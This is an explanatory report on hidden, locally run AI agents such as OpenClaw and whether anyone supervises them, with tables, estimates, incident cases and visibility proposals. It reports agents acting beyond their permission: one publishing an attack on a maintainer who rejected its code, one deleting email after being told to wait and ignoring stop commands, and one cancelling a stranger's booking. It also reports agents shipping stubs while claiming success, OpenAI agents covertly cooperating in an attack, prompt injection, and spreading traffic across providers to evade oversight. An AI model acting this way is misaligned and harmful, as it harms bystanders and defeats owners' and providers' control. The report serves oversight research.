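Too much precision is often the easiest warning sign to spot. The midpoint of the worked range on a logarithmic scale is 22,503, but an article that reported "22,503 hidden agents" would give five digits for a number that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A narrow range can be just as misleading. Justifying a range of 20,000 to 25,000 from this calculation would require knowing the product of all six uncertain inputs to within about 11% either way.

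A bad estimate may also change the unit without explanation, for example by turning 3.6 million downloads into 3.6 million users. It may combine an old scan with a recent user count and give no date for either. Or it may take the share of developers who have tried OpenClaw and apply it to everyone who owns a computer.

Circular evidence is harder to notice. Home Assistant's estimated total, for example, can't support the reporting fraction that went into calculating it.

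A simple test of a published range is to double or halve the least certain input and repeat the calculation. If the author admits the input could be wrong by that much and the new result falls outside the range, the range is too narrow.

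## Whether the least visible agents are the least supervised

Even an exact count of hidden agents would leave open whether anyone watches them.

### Visible, stoppable and watched

An agent may be visible to outsiders, open to intervention by a provider, or watched by its owner. These often go together, but not always. OpenClaw's makers can tell from a daily update check that an installation is running, but not what the agent is doing. A provider can stop an agent by refusing to answer its prompts, but may not notice that anything is wrong.

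A provider that can intervene can also see the agent's prompts, so only six combinations are possible.

| Can an outsider see it? | Can a provider intervene? | Does the owner watch it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | a coding agent that uses Claude while a programmer reads each change |
| yes | yes | no | an OpenClaw agent on a rented server whose owner has forgotten it but still pays for Claude |
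| yes | no | yes | the invoice agent with Qwen3.8 and default update checks, whose owner reads every message |
| yes | no | no | an abandoned agent with a local model on an exposed machine |
| no | no | yes | the invoice agent with update checks off and the same attentive owner |
| no | no | no | a silent local agent that nobody remembers |

Only the last two rows cover hidden agents. A larger share of hidden agents than of visible ones may be unsupervised.

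Accidental exposure doesn't amount to supervision either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) treats running a model locally as only one condition for keeping prompts confidential, because the software that serves the model can also fail to protect them. But someone who came across a leaked prompt would have no duty or power to stop the agent.

### What local inference removes and what it can keep

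A provider can look for misuse across all its customers, such as the same fraudulent message in a hundred accounts. If it finds that its model follows a type of malicious instruction, it can change the model or add a filter, and every customer's agent gets the fix with its next request. A copy of Qwen3.8 on a desktop stays the same until its owner replaces it.

| Control | With a provider | With local inference |
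|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | possible across all customers | none by an AI company |
| Account suspension | cuts the agent off from its model | impossible for the model, though Telegram or GitHub can close the accounts the agent uses there |
| Server-side fixes | reach every customer at once | the owner has to download a new model |
| Approval prompts | the framework can ask before an action | the same |
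| Logs | one set with the provider, one with the owner | the owner's only, though these can be complete |
| Off switch | the owner or the provider | the owner |

The owner therefore has all the tools needed to supervise the agent, but nothing makes the owner use them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) similarly argues that privacy in OpenClaw depends less on one company's practices than on how each owner sets up tools, isolation and auditing.

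### The case that hidden agents are less supervised

A hidden agent has lost a possible second observer. Suppose an owner stops a harmful run in time with probability o, and a provider independently stops it with probability p. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − o) × (1 − p)

With local inference, p is zero. The values below are illustrative.

| Owner stops it | Provider stops it | Either stops it | Same owner, local model |
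|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 71.5% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The provider matters most when the owner has forgotten the agent or wants it to do harm. For ordinary accidents, p is probably small. A provider that sees an agent deleting its owner's email has little reason to think the owner objects.

Suspending accounts may also push people who misuse AI into the hidden population. If a provider closes someone's account for fraud, that person can continue with a local model, which no company can take away.

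Owners can alter open-weight models, for example by training them to refuse fewer requests. Even an unaltered model may involve its owner less. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, the company trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear, and its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A small local model may be worse at recognising when to ask.

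A usage bill can reveal an agent that its owner has stopped thinking about. One person quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* discovered they were "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day", Sonnet being one of Anthropic's models. The heartbeats were automatic checks for scheduled work, and 48 a day is one every half hour, the same schedule as the invoice agent's. If each check used 20,000 tokens at $3 per million, the bill would come to about $86 a month. The invoice agent, at the average of 33 watts calculated earlier, uses about 24 kilowatt-hours a month. At 15 cents each, that is $3.60, which a household could easily overlook. (The token count and both prices are assumptions.)

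The bill is a weak safeguard, though. It shows that an agent is running but not what it is doing, and under a flat monthly subscription it may not even show that the agent is running.

### The case that they are supervised at least as well

Running an agent on a local model takes some skill, because the owner has to choose a model that fits in memory and work out why long prompts lose their instructions. A person who has done this probably knows where the logs are and how to stop the program, but someone who rented a server and followed a ten-minute guide may not.

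Home computers also get switched off. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in February that Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, ran scheduled jobs only while the computer was awake and the app was open. A local agent on a laptop also stops when the laptop sleeps, so much of its work may happen while the owner is at the keyboard. This does not apply to the Mac Minis that people buy to run agents day and night.

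Weaker models are less able to do damage through long, elaborate plans, but they may be easier for someone else to take over. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the model follows them. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* reports that Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, warned users against cheap or local models because they are "very gullible". The blog is hostile to OpenClaw, but Steinberger had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. A local agent that reads strangers' email could therefore need closer supervision than a more capable one.

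The agents that are easiest to find may have more careless owners, since many OpenClaw control pages became exposed through workarounds that careful owners avoid. If owners who are careless about network settings are also careless about what their agents do, exposed agents would be less supervised than hidden ones. Nobody has shown that the two go together, and an owner could secure a machine perfectly but never check what the agent on it is doing.

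### How people supervise agents that use a provider

Anthropic's study gives the most detailed figures on approval and interruption. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

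That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, users supplied missing context or corrections, in 17% they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help. Experienced people may also attempt harder tasks that need more correcting.

The larger problem is that these figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person has just started the task. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Someone who watches closely for that long may pay no attention to an agent that starts running at three in the morning.

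Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its API, the connection that programs such as OpenClaw use. In 73% of them, a person appeared to be involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude made these judgements too, and a manual check found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the shares are probably too high. But a customer might also review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

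The share of tool calls that involve a person can also differ greatly from the share of agents that a person supervises. Suppose ten supervised coding agents make 1,000 calls each, and 90 unwatched agents make ten calls each during their scheduled checks. People are involved in 92% of the calls (10,000 of 10,900) but supervise only 10% of the agents.

Some of the calls seem to come from persistent agents. One group, routine system checks during heartbeats, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk on Anthropic's ten-point scales. These agents therefore acted with little human direction but did little that could cause harm. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session. It can see that an agent checked a server at 3:00 and 3:30, but not whether anyone read the results.

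For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they oversee agents. The questions on permission requests went to 107 of the survey respondents, who could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
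| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

These figures are self-reported, and the real ones may well be worse. Even so, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people approving requests without paying close attention. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve. That figure alone can't show approval fatigue, though it is often taken as proof of it. If 93% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of them. A more useful measure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse, which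 requires a test in which someone knows which requests are harmful.

Salerno and colleagues describe one such test, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Automatic checks can also fail. Willison prefers Anthropic's auto mode to constant requests for approval, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

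### What is known about owners of local agents

No figures like Anthropic's exist for local agents, because no company receives their prompts. The closest evidence comes from people who run OpenClaw, whichever model they use, and from a few remarks by practitioners.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* analyses 73,093 Reddit posts in which people describe their own experience with OpenClaw. A language model labelled each post with the value at stake, such as privacy or affordability, and whether the agent supported it. The agent supported the value in 67.7% of posts about approval steps and other points where a person can intervene, compared with 54.6% of all posts. But the value was mostly unsupported in posts where the outcome users described was the effort of watching and checking an agent. People seem to like being able to intervene but dislike the work of supervising.

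Fewer than 3% of the Reddit posts were about approval steps, and about another 3% were about logs and other ways to see what an agent had done. Owners wrote far more about models and costs. An owner who reads the logs every morning may see no reason to post about it, so these percentages don't measure how many owners supervise their agents. The sample also leaves out everyone who doesn't write on Reddit, which probably includes many of the most private owners.

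A run can also fail without the owner noticing. One Reddit user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", delivering a placeholder instead of finished work. If the owner checks only whether the agent reports success, an agent with a weak model can appear to be working for weeks.

The responses Salerno and colleagues collected give mixed evidence about how carefully people might supervise agents they run at home. Nearly a third of respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, and a home agent is usually a personal project. But 57% were more willing to grant permissions when they trusted the tool or its maker, so owners of small local models that often make mistakes may trust them less and check them more.

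Three of the interviewees paid less attention when an agent ran in a controlled environment. An owner who puts an agent in a virtual machine reduces the damage it can do to the computer, but may also watch it less. If the agent can still send messages or publish articles, the virtual machine does not protect the people who receive or read them.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

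A few days after the agent published its piece about him, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it was still active on GitHub and that its unknown owner had not come forward. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to set up scheduled jobs that looked for GitHub projects, wrote code and submitted it. The agent switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything it did.

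This persistent agent had almost no supervision, but it was not hidden. Each provider could see part of its activity, GitHub hosted its account, and anyone could read its blog. One reader of Shambaugh's blog guessed that the agent used an open Chinese model. Even if that was right, a provider served the model, according to the operator.

The operator claimed to have given the agent "very little guidance" from day to day, and neither to have ordered the attack nor to have read it before publication. The agent did report the negative reactions to the operator, who says they told it to act more professionally. The operator therefore knew about the problem and could have shut the agent down, but let it run for six days after the post appeared.

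The operator had not altered the model's parameters either. The agent's personality file contained plain-English instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, so an agent's instructions can drift if nobody reads them. This can happen as easily with a provider's model as with a local one.

This account rests on the word of an anonymous person who has a reason to deny ordering the attack. Shambaugh believes the agent probably acted on its own. If the operator did order the attack, it was a case of misuse, and several providers still failed to prevent it.

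### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

That same month, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. She had not forgotten the agent and was watching it, but it began deleting her email anyway.

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Meta's safety director uses her phone to try to stop an OpenClaw agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept running commands. She ran to her Mac Mini and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of messages.

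Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the session grows too long for the model. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the summary left out her instruction to wait.

No one has independently confirmed this explanation. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public record contains no session logs or full transcript. These accounts also don't name the model, and we can't tell from the use of a Mac Mini whether the model ran locally.

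Supervising an agent requires being able to notice what it is doing and stop it. Yue noticed within minutes but could not stop the agent from her phone. If the model was on a provider's servers, the provider could have seen every command but would have had no obvious reason to intervene.

Her instruction to wait was also only text in the conversation, which the model could lose. A framework can instead block each deletion until the owner approves it, whatever the model remembers. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation describes action plans that wait for approval before any tool runs. This protection works equally well with a local model and may matter more there, because a home model with room for 32,000 tokens would reach compaction much sooner than a provider's model with several times as much room.

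### Other incidents, and what they can show

Three more incidents involved agents that a company could see or, in one case, ran itself. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the data on a user's Mac because it had included the symbol for the user's home folder in a list of folders to remove (Willison, 2025). Claude later found the mistake in the log, but the user could not recover the files from it.

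In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found that a gym's booking site let it cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on a stranger at the top of a waiting list, then told its owner that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The stranger had already lost their place by the time the owner read the message.

The third happened inside an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early warning signs should have led to a faster response. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says the agents worked in supposedly secure internal environments. OpenAI owned both the model and the servers, so it could hardly have had better access to the agents, but it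 still did not act in time.

| Incident | Model | Who could see the agent | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | several, from different providers | each provider in part, GitHub, the public | the operator, very little |
| Yue's email | not named | Yue, and a provider if she used one | Yue, who could not stop it from her phone |
| Files on a Mac | Claude | Anthropic and the user | the user learned the cause afterwards |
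| Gym booking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic and the owner | the owner got a message afterwards |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own | OpenAI | OpenAI, which responded too slowly |

Being visible to a provider clearly did not ensure that an agent was supervised. But the incidents can't show that hidden agents are safer. The kind of model is known in two of the OpenClaw incidents here, the attack on Shambaugh and the gym booking, and both involved a provider. If 90% of OpenClaw agents use a provider and local ones cause trouble equally often, the chance of that result is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

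Incidents with hidden agents are also less likely to become public. People learned about MJ Rathbun because its target wrote about it, and about Yue's inbox because she posted the screenshots. If a local agent ruins its owner's tax records, nobody else may hear of it.

An agent can act too quickly for an observer to stop it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after the software engineer Chris Boyd gave it access to his iMessage account. At one message a second, that would take less than nine minutes. An owner who reads the logs every evening, or a provider that reviews suspicious accounts the next day, would find out hours too late.

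### The worst-case range

Without data on hidden agents, the share of all persistent agents that nobody supervises can only be bounded. Let h be the share of agents that are hidden, v the share of visible agents that are unsupervised, and q the share of hidden agents that are unsupervised. The overall share is

U = (1 − h) × v + h × q

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of agents are hidden and that 30% of the visible ones are unsupervised. Then

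U = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × q = 0.06 + 0.8 × q

The overall share of unsupervised agents is 6% if every hidden agent is supervised (q = 0) and 86% if none is (q = 1). Any value in between is consistent with the two figures.

The width of this range is always h, because the only unknown is what happens among the hidden agents.

| Hidden share (illustrative) | Lowest overall share | Highest overall share |
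|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 37% |
| 40% | 18% | 58% |
| 80% | 6% | 86% |

When most agents are hidden, better data on the visible ones would barely help, even if Anthropic studied millions more sessions. If v were known only to lie between 20% and 40%, the range in the last row would be 4% to 88%, not much wider than before. If only 1% of agents are hidden, data from visible agents are nearly enough to determine the overall figure, although they still provide no information about the hidden ones.

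The data can't narrow this range without an assumption about how well hidden agents are supervised. If they are supervised no better than visible ones, q is at least 30% and the overall share lies between 30% and 86%. If they are supervised no worse, the overall share lies between 6% and 30%. The disagreement about careful hobbyists and forgotten machines is over which assumption to make, and the evidence so far supports neither well enough to rely on it.

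### A study that could narrow it

A survey that asked owners whether they supervise their agents would mostly measure what they think of themselves. Researchers could learn more by taking a random sample of computers, asking each owner to list the agents running on theirs, and then inspecting the computers with permission. Any agent they found that the owner had not listed would be a forgotten one. If they found 40 hidden agents and the owners had listed 34 of them, then 15% would be forgotten and therefore unsupervised. Recruiting people who say they own an agent would miss all of the forgotten ones.

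For the other agents, researchers could test whether the owner notices unusual behavior. With the owner's consent, a small test program would wait for a random day in the next three months, then make the agent do something harmless but clearly out of place, such as creating a text file every hour in a folder the owner has told it to leave alone. The program would record when the owner stopped this behavior, and would end the test after a week if the owner had not.

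Half the agents could mention the files in their chat messages, and the other half could record them only in the transcript. Owners who notice the files only in the first case are reading the messages but not the transcript. A separate drill would test whether owners can intervene. Researchers would ask each owner, at an agreed time of day but on an unannounced date, to stop the agent immediately from wherever the owner was. Yue's experience suggests that some attentive owners would fail.

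Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as stopping an agent in time. Three minutes was too slow to save Yue's email, but stopping MJ Rathbun within a day would have cut short its activity after the attack. It would make sense to report results for several time limits, such as ten minutes, a day and a week.

Researchers would compare the hidden agents with persistent agents in the same framework that have similar tasks and permissions but use a provider for inference. Comparing them with interactive Claude Code sessions would mix up the effect of local inference with the effect of having a person at the keyboard. If the true unsupervised rates were 30% for visible agents and 50% for hidden ones, researchers would need about 93 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 30% and 40%, they would need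 about 356 in each group.

Such a comparison would show whether hidden agents are less supervised, but not whether local inference is the cause. To test that, researchers could recruit owners with suitable hardware and randomly assign half to use a local model for three months and half to use a provider's model. If the two groups supervised their agents equally closely, any difference in the first comparison would probably come from the kind of people who choose local models.

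Researchers could test an early version in a laboratory to check that the planted events are noticeable and do no damage. They could use a setup similar to the one in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), where students used OpenClaw for five tasks on a prepared computer filled with invented tuition statements, meeting notes and internship offers. This setup could not measure everyday supervision, because a student who has sat down for a half-hour session is already watching the agent.

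Taking part would make people more watchful. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing events in the first month with events in the third, when the novelty should have worn off. Owners who value privacy would want to know what leaves their computer. The program could store only the kind of event and how long the owner took to stop it. Owners could read this file before sending it or copying it onto a paper form.

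Some owners would still refuse, and they might differ from those who agree. If the study represents a share c of the hidden agents, the rest could be anything from fully supervised to fully unsupervised, so the width of the range falls from h to

h × (1 − c)

Suppose again that 80% of agents are hidden and 30% of the visible ones are unsupervised. If the study represented 30% of the hidden agents and found 20% of those unsupervised, the unsupervised share of all agents would be between about 11% and 67%. If it represented 90% of the hidden agents and again found 20% unsupervised, the range would narrow to between about 20% and 28%.

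## Making local agents countable, and the cost to privacy

A regulator or the maker of an agent framework has several ways to make local agents more visible. None would find every hidden agent, and most would also collect information about people whose agents do no harm.

| Option | What it would reveal | Whom it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by companies that rent out servers | large groups of agents on rented hardware | home computers, small rentals | surveillance of many innocent customers |
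| Identifiers demanded by websites and other services | agents that act on those services | agents that pass as people or never go there | less anonymity, stolen identifiers |
| Watermarks and model fingerprints | which model wrote a text, or which model another descends from | private output, altered models | false matches, effort that owners can undo |
| Identity checks on model downloads | who fetched a model | copies and earlier downloads | a list of people who took a legal file |
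| Anonymous counts | how many willing installations are running | owners who turn the count off | small if the design works |
| Consenting panels | how common and how well supervised agents are | people who refuse | money, and access to volunteers' computers |
| Compulsory registration | owners who comply | people with a reason to hide | a list of private owners |

### Oversight by computing providers

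Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and logs for later investigation. Providers can apply all three most easily. But people can run a downloaded model on rented or home hardware, or combine systems from several companies so that each company sees only part of what the agent does. MJ Rathbun's operator did something similar in 2026 by switching between providers.

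Chan and colleagues first consider computing providers, the companies that rent out servers, as a way to reach agents that model companies can't. Someone who runs a vast number of agents uses a noticeable amount of computing power, and renting it may be cheaper than buying the hardware. A provider that recognised such a deployment could ask the customer to prove that the agents have identifiers or keep logs.

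This would work best for the most capable open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, which takes at least 18 data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so many who want to run the model themselves would have to rent it. Qwen3.8 27B can run on a desktop at home, with no rented hardware. Computing providers might notice a thousand agents in one rented cluster, but they would have no records of a thousand agents that each ran in a different home.

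The amount of computing power doesn't show what a customer is doing with it, either, since the same 18 cards could serve an ordinary chatbot. To find out, the computing provider would have to examine the customer's traffic or software, and Chan and colleagues warn that the provider could then infer sensitive information. They also point out that a few companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at one of those companies could give attackers the same information.

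### Identifiers at the point of action

An agent running on a home computer usually has to use someone else's service to buy a ticket, publish an article or move money. Those services could refuse agents that lack an identifier, without anyone searching homes. A bank, for example, could accept payments only from agents whose identifiers show they are authorized to pay.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a second paper led by Alan Chan, describes how this might work. Each running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history, would have a unique label called an agent ID. The ID could link to certificates containing claims about the agent, such as how much autonomy it has. It could also link to a legal identity, as a licence plate links a car to a person. That link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only in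 a legal case, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

An agent ID that stayed the same everywhere would let investigators connect harmful actions on different sites. Existing identifiers do this poorly, because a login token identifies an agent on only one service and an internet address can change or belong to several people.

Giving each agent one ID shared across services would make counting easier but reduce privacy. Suppose five services each report 10,000 distinct agents. If every agent uses all five, the total is 10,000, and if no agent uses more than one, it is 50,000. The services could find the total by comparing IDs, but whoever compared them would also learn which services each agent uses. Giving each agent a different ID on every service would prevent this tracking but make the total uncertain again. Shared IDs would also prevent failed matches in capture–recapture,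 though the estimate would still miss agents that use none of the services.

An ID wouldn't necessarily show that the model runs locally. The information attached to it could include the model and the computing provider, but a blank provider field might mean that the owner runs the model at home or that they didn't fill it in.

Services would also struggle to make agents use IDs. Many websites serve ordinary software that has no IDs, as well as agents, so they can't refuse everything without one. An agent can also use a website through a browser, as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest agent channels, separate entrances only for agents, perhaps with higher limits on requests. In 2025 they expected demand for these channels because agents had trouble with pages designed for people, but they warned that this might not last. By 2026 the web agents that Kang and colleagues tested could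 fill in forms on such pages, so the channels would now have to attract agents mainly through speed or better access.

If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a service with a widely used agent channel could close that channel and leave the site open to people. This would stop hidden agents that used the channel, even though no AI company could warn their owners.

Identifiers could create new dangers for owners. Someone could steal an ID and use it, and an attacker who learned which sites an agent visits could plant instructions there. Less anonymity could also expose people to harassment or discourage whistleblowers. Certificates may give false assurance. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites whose privacy policies were certified by the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certification.

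People who run their own models could also come under pressure to give up local inference if banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies. Those companies might then log far more than necessary, or serve some users badly, such as speakers of less common languages. *Visibility into AI Agents* offers Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as an example of how to avoid this. A similar body could certify an ID for an agent running on a home computer without requiring its owner to switch to a provider.

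### What a signed identity can prove

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) goes further into the cryptography. It proposes combining a signed identity with a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour and proof of the owner's permission. Its main example is a bot that trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers.

The bot has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can look up. A service sends it a fresh message, the bot signs the message with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public one. This proves that the bot controls the registered identity. Before a trade goes through, the blockchain software also checks that

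authorised = registered owner AND permission for this action AND within the permitted dates AND not revoked

In the example, Alice allows her bot to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, before it goes through. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice has 44 blocks, or nearly nine minutes, to stop a trade after the bot submits it.

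Such a delay puts an off switch outside the owner's computer and works the same way wherever the model runs. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone, but an email service that held mass deletions for ten minutes might have let her cancel them. Ramil and colleagues' scheme would not have helped her directly, because it controls actions on a blockchain.

The model fingerprint is harder to rely on. It is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and even a small change to them produces a different code. A copy of Qwen3.8 compressed to 4 bits would not match the original. The service also never sees the parameters, so it can't check directly that the registered model is the one running.

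The scheme looks for changes in behaviour instead. Alice's bot normally has a delay of 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the delay moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a delay of 280 milliseconds sets it off but one of 230 does not. A different model with similar speed could pass this test, and an owner who started a video game on the same graphics card might set off the alarm without changing the model.

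Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that this check can raise false alarms and miss changes, and that published performance data could help competitors work out a bot's trading strategy. The scheme can prove which registered owner is responsible, but it can't make a pseudonymous owner pay for damage beyond any money locked up in advance.

### Monitoring after the weights are downloaded

Developers of open-weight models could try to track the models themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) considers how. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, but the framework openly acknowledges that once people have downloaded a model, its developer has no central point from which to observe its use.

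The framework suggests that developers study misuse of similar hosted models, examine altered versions that people publish, and share warnings and incident reports. These indirect signals may show what kinds of misuse to expect from local agents, but not how many of those agents there are. If a provider finds 500 accounts attempting a new fraud, the number of local agents attempting it could be 5 or 5,000.

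A watermark is a pattern that a detector can find in a model's output. In one simple design, the software divides the possible next tokens into two halves before choosing each one, using a secret rule, and slightly favours one half. Ordinary text should contain about equal numbers from each half. If G of a text's T tokens come from the favoured half, the detector calculates

z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

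With 130 favoured tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts would reach. With 13 out of 20, the share is the same but z is only about 1.3, and ordinary text would score at least that high about 13% of the time. A short Telegram message about an overdue bill would therefore contain too few tokens for reliable detection.

The owner can also switch off a watermark of this kind, because it depends on the software that chooses the tokens. Developers can instead train a watermark into the parameters, but Casper and colleagues report that current ones can become undetectable after compression, further training, merging with another model or pruning, which removes some of the parameters. Compression is the biggest problem for counting local agents because many models fit on a home computer only when compressed, so an owner could erase the watermark without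 knowing it existed.

Even a permanent watermark would identify only the model. Text from Qwen3.8 would carry the same pattern whether the model ran at home or on a company's server, and whether the prompt came from an agent or from a person chatting. If an agent only renames files, outsiders may never see text to test.

Model fingerprints help trace where a model came from. Some are hidden responses that a developer trains into a model to recognise later copies. Researchers can also compare the parameters of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons with current methods. The resulting family tree of published models would not show how many computers run each one. The same researchers reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language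 models from 2025 and found no mention of methods for tracing models, though some developers may have used them without saying so.

Tse and colleagues think the main places left to check identities and monitor usage are the sites that distribute models and the businesses that build on those models. Hugging Face could ask people who download powerful models for their names. Investigators would then have a list of people to contact about a dangerous flaw, though it would have the same gaps as any other download record. Someone can also upload an altered copy of a model without its restrictions.

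Licence terms are no easier to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. It also reports that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its parameters. Early access of this kind can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still observe them, but not how many people will run the model later.

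### Which rules could reach an owner

Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill in the US Congress could apply to some individuals. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

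The broad definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part matters for open-weight models because their owners can retrain them. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the banned traits. If a court agreed, and also decided that running a model at home counts as deploying it, the owner of a sufficiently capable local agent could be breaking the law.

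The summary does not include a register of local agents, and the ban could make them harder to count. An owner who feared prosecution would have good reason to turn off update checks, which would hide an agent that had been visible.

Other measures mainly target developers and publishers. An earlier US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would cover training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the open release of covered systems, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It would also call for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously, which might later affect companies that rent out servers.

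Tse and colleagues explain that in the EU, a person who substantially changes a general-purpose model's abilities or risks may take on the duties of its provider. Someone who only runs Qwen3.8 to sort invoices has made no such change. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempts individuals from the duties of deployers (users of AI systems) when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. In China, a framework from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 calls on model providers and open-source communities to tell users about their security responsibilities and prohibited uses.

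### Whether private computing should need reporting

Many people would object to reporting what they run on their own computers, especially those who chose a local model for privacy. Tse and colleagues count private and offline use among the benefits of open-weight models. An agent that can read its owner's letters, bills and calendar may also reveal a lot about that person. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that information about agents that act for people could amount to information about those people, and that governments could abuse it.

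Compulsory registration would probably also miss the people it was meant to find. Suppose there are 100,000 local agents, and the owners of 1,000 of them use them for crime. If 60% of the other owners register but only 5% of the criminals do, the register will list 59,400 harmless agents and 50 criminal ones. It will miss 950 of the 1,000 agents that matter most and create a large list of private owners for someone to steal. (These numbers are illustrative.)

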